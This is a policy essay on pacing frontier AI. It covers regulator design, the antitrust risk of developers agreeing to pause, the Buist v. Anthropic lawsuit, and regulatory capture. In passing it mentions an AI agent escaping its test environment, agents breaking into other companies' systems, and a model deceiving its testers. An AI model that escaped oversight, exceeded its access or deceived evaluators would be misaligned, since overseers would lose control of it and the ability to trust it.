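### Who would run the rule

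Developers know the technology best and could set up their own oversight body fastest. The planned Standards Authority would be such a body. But its members would be judging their own compliance, and without a law they could leave whenever a limit became too expensive.

A state agency can compel companies to open their records and can bind those that never agreed to the rule. But it would struggle to hire people who understand frontier training, since developers pay far more than governments do. In Amodei's outline, government agencies or outside organisations they license would do the tests.

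Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a third arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the results.

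Competition among regulators could also lower standards, because a developer would want to hire the most lenient one. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how large this problem can be. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories in that group cut their pollution. The experiment is a good reason to change the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor, although a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a claim about an AI model's intentions.

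Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to join, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give companies a reason to join, but it would reduce the pressure that liability puts on them to prevent harm. A company that expected few lawsuits would have little reason to join.

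Amodei rejects that exchange. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses his arguments that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from liability, and that states should mostly be free to set stricter rules than federal law. A developer could then pass every required test and still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness, so it would keep its reason to look for dangers the regulator had not thought of.

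## Is it legal for competing AI developers to agree to slow down?

Without a law that binds them all, developers would need an agreement to be sure of slowing down together, and agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law. No court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI development. Older cases suggest that American developers may lawfully cooperate on safety in many ways, but that a direct agreement to pause would carry serious legal risk.

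### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between two carmakers to develop a battery that neither could afford alone would probably be legal.

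Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning they refuse to hear any justification. Price-fixing is the best known. Agreements to limit output are another, because producers who jointly make less can charge more.

Whether a court applies the rule of reason or the per se rule often decides the case. In 2009 the law professor Michael Carrier reported that plaintiffs had failed to show harm to competition in 97% of the rule-of-reason cases courts had decided over about ten years. Plaintiffs in per se cases don't have to show that harm. The Justice Department brings criminal charges for per se violations, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive.

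Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that rivals who agreed to pause would be promising each other not to build or launch new models. If a court saw that promise as a limit on output, it would be illegal per se. The comparison to an output limit is imperfect, because developers could keep selling their current models during a pause and would be limiting only the supply of better ones. But customers would then pay the same subscription for a product that improves more slowly, and the developers might even profit from the delay.

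The American government has challenged an agreement to slow innovation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog. The companies settled without a trial, so the case set no precedent on which legal test applies to such agreements. The delay also harmed public health, whereas AI developers would argue that a slowdown protects the public.

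### The engineers' safety defence

The main obstacle to defending a pause on safety grounds is the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed structures would endanger the public. This is close to the argument that competition makes AI developers less careful.

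The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so nobody could defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It did not ask whether the society was right about the danger. It called the society's defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

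Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. The size of the possible disaster distinguishes AI better than harm to outsiders does, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The design of the agreement is also a better distinction, because the engineers' ban covered every job, however safe, while a coordinated pause would start only after a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

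These differences might persuade a court to weigh a pause's effects on competition instead of condemning it outright. The developers could still lose, because this test, the rule of reason, counts only benefits to competition, and preventing deaths is not one. They would need to argue that a pause helps the market itself, for example by preventing a disaster that would destroy customers' trust in every AI company.

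In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court weighed the effects of a limit on output, a cap on televised college football games, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. It did so because sports teams need some common rules to have a product at all, but it still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would struggle to get the same treatment, since they have sold models for years without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

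### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest

Felstead ranks versions of a coordinated pause by how firmly each commits the developers. The table adds lighter forms of cooperation, whose positions reflect the concerns he raises about them.

| Arrangement | Legal exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
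| Sharing safety findings and incident reports | Low | It limits nobody's output, unless companies also share commercial plans |
| Testing one another's models | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | Testers may learn what a rival will release next |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | They can delay products or exclude rivals |
| Separate contracts with one auditor who can trigger pauses | High, but more defensible than a direct pact | One company's failed test stops another's work |
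| A contract among developers to pause | Highest | A court may treat it as a limit on output |

A small change can make an arrangement legally riskier. If a developer tells its rivals that an AI agent escaped through a particular flaw in its test environment, it helps them fix the same flaw. If it adds that it will therefore delay its next model until March, and the others reply with their own new dates, the exchange begins to look like an agreement about releases.

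Companies can also use standards against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that one of the steel companies was not immune from antitrust law. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit buyers if the process stops companies with a stake in the result from controlling it.

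Developers also could not hide an agreement among themselves by signing separate contracts with an auditor. Toys "R" Us persuaded several toymakers, one by one, to limit the toys they supplied to discount warehouse clubs. Each agreed on the understanding that the others would too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that this amounted to an agreement among the toymakers.

Even OpenAI's charter could raise antitrust problems. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead explains that a promise to stop competing with a safer project could count as OpenAI's own decision rather than an agreement. But OpenAI also promises to start assisting that project, which presumably requires the other company's consent. If the two companies then agreed that OpenAI would drop a product, the agreement might illegally limit output.

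### Why an effective pause proves the agreement

To rely on a joint pause, each developer needs the others to commit, report failed tests, let someone check that they have stopped, and face a penalty if they cheat. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire", because the same features would show a court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but developers could break it more easily.

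George Stigler argued in 1964 that a price-fixing cartel will collapse unless its members can detect secret discounts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can similarly fail if developers see one another's internal progress too late. An evaluator who told each developer whether its rivals were keeping to an agreed speed would solve that problem, but the evaluator's testimony would also help plaintiffs in an antitrust suit.

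The law allows competitors to slow down without an agreement, provided each decides independently. They may watch and respond to one another, as petrol stations do when they match the prices across the road. On this view, Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day waiting period are lawful, and so would be a rival's decision to copy them. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model also requires no contract. But developers would need to see each other's unreleased work, and arranging to share it could itself become evidence of an agreement.

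Publicly offering to slow down if competitors do can carry antitrust risk. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Two decades earlier, an executive of the coupon publisher Valassis had used a public call with analysts to propose terms for ending a price war with its only rival. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department, charged Valassis in 2006 with inviting collusion, although the rival had not agreed to anything, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's offer concerned safety, not prices, but the case shows that an offer is not necessarily legal just because it is public.

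### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

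The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual because almost all of it is public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that they say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the same-day replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as the acceptance. For confirmation, they cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite the July employee petition as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

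The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which private companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They do not claim that the safety worries are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" would itself be dangerous.

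To get past the first stage, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, since each might have reached the same decision alone. The confirmed talks between three of the defendants help the plaintiffs, but those companies were planning a Standards Authority, so they may have discussed tests rather than the pace of development. The case against Musk's company looks weaker, because "Dario is right" is an opinion, not a commitment.

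Proving a loss may be harder still, because the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. Models kept improving quickly during the autumn, and Anthropic announced its delay only after the lawsuit began. If 20 million subscribers each received $2 a month less value for a year, their loss would be $480 million, which the law would triple to $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which would require them to show only a threat of harm.

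No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The lawsuit could affect the companies even if it fails, because any developer considering a firmer agreement now has an example of what may follow. Felstead lists the risks a company's lawyers have to consider: years of litigation, triple damages, further class actions, and state attorneys general who do not have to follow federal policy.

### The request for a waiver

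Amodei had expected the problem, writing in his September essay that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between developers, which would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

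The plaintiffs in the lawsuit present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The request is probably lawful, because the Supreme Court has since *Noerr* (1961) protected companies that jointly lobby the government. However, judges can sometimes admit lobbying as evidence of a company's purpose. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant talks about speed and Altman meant outside testing, which each company can arrange on its own.

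Officials were mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

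By October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This went further than Amodei's request for a waiver covering conversations, and the Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging." Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that one senior American official was more open in September, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

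Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, is also critical of self-regulation. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she called earlier attempts by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to help regulate AI. She was talking about the White House Accord, which does not limit the speed of AI development and so carries much less antitrust risk than a pause.

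The government's part in the accord would not protect companies that used the accord's meetings to agree on a slowdown, because only Congress can create an exemption from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of oil companies for raising petrol prices together, and held that they would not have been immune even if federal officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it.

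### Ways to make cooperation lawful

The quickest remedy is for the FTC and the Justice Department to explain what they would allow. In 2000 they published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally leave alone. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since begun to write new ones. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (July 2026), several antitrust experts asked the agencies to restore the safety zones.

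Restoring the old antitrust safety zones would do little for the leading AI developers. The general zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and the research zone required at least three independent rivals doing comparable work. Neither covered agreements that are illegal per se. New guidelines would have to address AI safety directly, and Felstead suggests they describe when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to an agreement to pause.

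A developer can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Reviews can be slow, but during the 2020 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days. A favourable letter would reassure companies about the federal government, but neither it nor new guidelines would stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing.

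The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. The Act could cover joint safety experiments and shared test results. But it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes an amendment to allow temporary restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk and are subject to review.

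The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by giving companies an antitrust exemption when they exchange information about cyber threats. It might cover a warning about how OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, but it would be a poor fit for a finding that a model had learned to deceive its testers. Felstead proposes adding AI to the act explicitly or writing a similar law for frontier models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill intended to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

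The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Officials would have to argue that slowing AI serves national defence, which is the opposite of what Trump has said.

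Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal avenues give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. He is probably right about research, testing and incident reports, but those avenues are much less promising for an agreement to limit the speed of development.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. Some thought current law was enough, and one of these preferred regulating AI in advance to relying on developers' incentives. The most common view was that the agencies should give guidance but Congress should not create an exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive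 standards. At least one expert thought explicit coordination needed either guidance or an exemption.

The experts also disagreed about whether the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation. One believed it could. Another objected that it would invite agencies and courts to weigh harm to competition against safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and which the agencies are not qualified to do. If the second expert is right, guidance can clarify how the law treats shared research and testing, but it cannot make an agreement to pause legal.

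A statute that ordered developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger would avoid the legal problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. It would also bind a developer that refused to join such an agreement. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The position in the European Union

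An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Article 101 allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. The Commission's regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, recognises such benefits when partners contribute complementary skills. Developers could try to defend a pause on these grounds, but they would have to show that no milder measure would work, and a pact among all the leading companies would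 leave little competition over speed. The head of EU antitrust enforcement has also suggested that competition reduces the risks of AI.

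## Would coordination protect the largest companies from competition?

A law ordering every developer to slow down would not break antitrust law, but it could still leave customers with fewer companies to choose from. Critics on the left and the right suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want this outcome. However, a rule can protect established companies even if all its supporters are sincere, so its design matters at least as much as their motives.

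### Compliance costs and small developers

Some safety duties cost a small company almost as much as a large one. Suppose risk assessments, audits and a security team cost any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.4% of a $5 billion training budget but 20% of a $100 million one. The small developer would have to raise more money or cut its training budget by a fifth.

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argues that Anthropic can hire people to deal with a complex framework and a ten-person start-up cannot. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson argues that audits are a fixed cost, while the cost of liability grows with what a product does. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote the column with only a few edits from him.

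Older industries offer some evidence that rules can favor large companies. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman thinks large companies cope far better than small ones with the cost of American drug trials. He also blames the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 for the exit of many small banks. He accepts that such rules may do more good than harm. The banking example is less clear, because the number of American commercial banks had already fallen from about 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 6,500 by 2010.

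Legislators usually respond by exempting small developers. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, takes about 70 million chip-hours if each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, so the developer with a $100 million budget would be exempt. The European threshold is a tenth as high, so a run costing about $14 million would reach it.

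The exemption shrinks as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell 30% a year, the $140 million run would cost less than $100 million after one year. Ball warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate companies than individual models. Some AI measures already do this by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million. But a newcomer with billions from investors and no sales would be exempt, however dangerous its models were.

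### Why a company might welcome a costly rule

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more (Salop and Scheffman, 1983, *Raising Rivals' Costs*). Suppose a rule adds $1 a month to a large developer's cost of serving each customer and $3 to a small rival's. If the market price rises by $2 a month, the large developer earns $1 more per customer and the small one earns $1 less.

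Salop and Scheffman (1987) argued in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that raising a rival's costs is a more credible threat than predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to drive a rival out. Raising a rival's costs can also work even if the rival stays in business.

Hviid and Olczak (2016) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a well-placed company can gain from a higher fixed cost even when it affects the company as much as its rivals. Suppose two developers each earn $30 million a year, and either would earn $80 million alone. A rule that costs each of them $35 million a year turns both profits into annual losses of $5 million. If one developer has richer investors and can wait until the other gives up, it will then earn $45 million a year, up from $30 million before the rule.

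Rules often serve the public and a private interest at once. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) describes limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks across the 48 states were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, and where the roads were better. So the limits reflected both the railways' interests and a reasonable concern about damage to weak roads.

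An AI safety rule could have the same mixture of causes. Anthropic supports audits that it already undergoes, which could reflect a plan to burden its rivals, a sincere belief that audits prevent disasters, or both.

### Where regulators get their experts

Stigler argued more broadly that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. One reason is Olson's point about small groups, that a few companies can organise more easily than millions of customers. The writer Cory Doctorow, a left-wing critic of large technology companies, has long argued that concentration makes this worse, because a handful of executives can agree on what to ask for when a hundred could not.

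A regulator of frontier training would also depend on developers for information and staff. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of both problems. Companies can influence a decision by choosing which facts to supply (informational lobbying), and officials may go easy on companies they hope to join later (the revolving door).

Karpf expects the same trouble with embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply to Anthropic. If Anthropic investors match that pay, he argues, the evaluators will not be independent. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

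For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues governments consider, and nine described companies controlling information. The experts mostly feared that this influence would produce weak rules, no rules or the wrong priorities. The interviews record opinions, so they cannot show how often companies succeed.

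A decision that the industry likes may still serve the public. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to a book of case studies, discusses the American radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies. Historians often attribute the decision to broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors out. But Moss and a colleague found no evidence that broadcasters had improperly influenced it, and listeners and radio manufacturers had supported it too.

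### Limits on open-weight models

Open-weight models are often the cheapest competitors to the leading developers' models. Anyone with suitable chips can run one and sell access, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the model. The developer of a closed model has to charge more to recover its training costs, and it can do so only for work that customers would not trust to an open-weight model.

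A rule could stop open-weight models from competing without mentioning them. A law requiring developers to withdraw any model that fails a test, or to monitor how people use it, would in practice ban open-weight models. Coordinated pausing would have a similar effect on the developers that joined it.

The investor Marc Andreessen warned in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), he and his business partner Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023 of lobbying to capture AI regulation. These critics also had a stake in the outcome, since Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups and Meta was publishing its models' weights.

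The safety argument for limits on open-weight models is also serious. Criminals can use these models as easily as start-ups can, and can remove the safeguards with little computing power. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open-weight models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

A narrower rule would delay publication only for models that fail specific tests, such as whether they help design a pathogen. Even a delay could affect competition, because three months of compulsory tests would roughly double the lag of Moonshot's best model behind the leaders. But an American law might not delay Moonshot. It might mainly hold back American open-weight developers such as Amazon, giving customers who want a cheap model more reason to choose a Chinese one.

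### Slowing everyone by the same amount

A joint slowdown could protect incumbents without adding to compliance costs. Suppose one developer is three months behind the leader and a rule halves every developer's rate of progress. The follower now needs six months to reach the leader's current level. The companies stay in the same order, and each can sell a model for longer before a better one replaces it.

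Customers would pay for some of this. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold each year. If that fall took two years instead, the cost would fall only 3.6-fold in the first year, and customers would then pay 3.6 times as much as they would have without the rule. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

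People with very different politics have complained that coordination would protect the largest companies from competition. David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Zack Kass, who used to work at OpenAI, uses similar language in *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (Information Age, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the left-leaning Washington Monthly, supports structured safety talks but rejects the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse". The exemption had some support in Congress, where senators tried to attach one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense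 bill*).

The complaint that coordination protects the largest companies is much weaker if the rule binds only the leaders. Moonshot or a new American company could then catch up while Anthropic waited, as the follower does under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That would increase competition but also bring more developers to the point where the danger begins. A rule that binds everyone prevents this but preserves the leaders' advantage, so no speed limit can fully avoid both problems.

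The effect on competition also depends on the kind of limit. Amodei's proposed waiting period would not by itself stop a developer from selling a new model, although that model's successors would probably arrive later.

### Evidence from European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations use personal data since May 2018, is the best-studied recent example of a technology rule that may have helped incumbents. Vipra and Korinek note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has cited it as a template for AI, and that some analysts think he likes it because large companies can comply more easily than smaller ones.

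In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation affected competition among companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

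Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after. All of the sites' suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimated that the law caused about a third of apps to leave and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters.

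These studies compare periods before and after the law, so other changes could explain part of the results. But a sudden drop across thousands of websites in the week the law took effect is hard to attribute to anything else. There is fairly strong evidence that privacy law helped Google in the short run, but weaker evidence of a lasting, market-wide effect.

Unlike the GDPR, which covers even very small businesses, a rule on frontier training with a high compute threshold would exempt them. But exempt companies could still lose customers. Under the GDPR, websites may have dropped small suppliers because they were unsure whether those suppliers complied. A hospital choosing an AI model might prefer one that the planned Standards Authority had approved, even if the law did not require approval. If the Authority's founders wrote standards that only their own methods could meet, they could gain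 an advantage without any law.

### How developers have lobbied

Leading developers have not consistently supported binding rules that exempt few small companies, as we would expect if they wanted rules mainly as a barrier to newcomers. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. A month later, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's strictest category. Vipra and Korinek report that Google and Microsoft also pressed the EU to regulate companies that build products on AI models instead of those that make the models.

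California's Senate Bill 1047 was a clearer test. It would have required developers to prepare safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted nearly all start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, as did Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, which argued that it would still hurt start-ups. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

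Developers and investors have since spent heavily on both sides. A political fund that opposes strict AI rules started in 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls the industry's policy promises "fickle", because companies that presented themselves as "pro-regulation" in 2023 later changed their position.

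This record mostly fits what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, in which companies try to weaken or remove rules. Moss and Carpenter think this has become considerably more common than efforts to build barriers to entry. Anthropic is the main exception, and Karpf argues that it supports only rules that would give it an advantage. But large companies can oppose a strict law and still support a mild one that burdens their rivals. Their opposition to SB 1047 suggests they expected the bill to hurt them more than it helped them, but it is weak evidence of how they would use a Standards Authority of their own.

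### Competition without coordination

Newcomers already face large barriers without a common rule. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that a few entrenched companies control the technologies on which many new AI applications depend. They argue that regulating in advance would work better than bringing antitrust suits later, and could help companies that build on AI models innovate.

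Other scholars worry less. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) defends partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies as an efficient division of labour, in which the technology companies supply money and computing and the developers build models. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that user data matters less than it did. Developers increasingly train models in virtual environments where the models learn by doing, so having many customers does not automatically increase a company's lead. A newcomer would still need money to build those environments and run the training.

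If few companies can enter the market anyway, a rule would do less harm to competition. But it could still reduce competition among the existing leaders, and Vipra and Korinek explain why this could be good or bad for safety. Concentration eases the pressure to cut safety work and gives a regulator fewer companies to watch, and on those grounds a responsible monopolist would be preferable to an all-out race.

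However, a monopolist would earn larger profits and could spend them on bigger training runs. It could buy up scarce chips and hire scarce staff, and so build dangerous models sooner than several smaller companies would. It would have more money to lobby against safety enforcement. And if most businesses depended on one model, a flaw in it could disrupt them all at once.

Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to challengers while holding the companies in it to high safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities. These aims can conflict. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of developers, so a safeguard for competition that brings in another developer could reduce safety by more than lower prices would justify. A challenger that could enter but has not might restrain prices without adding another developer to the race,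 although it would also give the leaders a reason to hurry.

### Liability instead of approval

Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of an approval process. The EU is also strengthening liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 it will hold makers of standalone software strictly liable for defective products, so victims will not have to prove carelessness. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly for general laws on harm and fraud, because laws written for one technology go out of date and give large companies a chance to shape them.

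Some critics on the left also want to hold developers liable for harm. Karpf cites Lina Khan's view that the FTC could do much more to hold AI companies liable under its existing powers. He and Sacks therefore both favor liability, although Karpf also wants stronger government oversight.

Liability avoids the fixed cost of audits, but a start-up with little money may be unable to pay for insurance or for one large lawsuit. Liability also does little about a disaster that would cost more than the developer is worth. Erickson complained that Amodei's September essay left liability out, but the law Amodei outlined in November would keep liability alongside audits.

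### Safeguards against entrenchment

American aviation shows why the criteria for granting a licence matter. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly the main routes between cities, and an applicant had to show that the public needed its service. By 1971, when George Stigler published "The Theory of Economic Regulation", the board had admitted no new major airline since 1938. The FAA's certificate, by contrast, depends on whether the airline is safe. An AI licence should likewise go to any developer that meets the safety standard, whether or not the market already has enough AI models.

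A limit on speed should also expire unless legislators renew it. Otherwise, companies that depend on it will defend it after the danger has passed. One antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred agency guidance to an exemption passed by Congress partly because officials can change or withdraw guidance more easily. But if the limit has an expiry date, a developer may wait for it to end, or lobby against renewing it just when models become more dangerous.

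A public agency could administer the limit so that competitors never have to negotiate with one another. Each developer would report its plans to the agency and learn only what it had to do. Where companies do need to meet, the rules should ban any discussion of prices, customers or release dates, and an official should attend and keep minutes, because an unmonitored ban would be easy to ignore. Vipra and Korinek also warn that companies evaluating one another's models could agree to be lenient. Outside evaluators would partly address this, provided that developers do not choose or pay them.

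It is hard to pay evaluators in a way that keeps them effective. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled private regulators that can spend money on better detection, while developers observe how much they spend. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe developer caught, a regulator good enough to deter every developer from unsafe conduct catches nobody and earns nothing, so it has no incentive to maintain its detection. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This works only if the government has enough expertise to discover what they missed.

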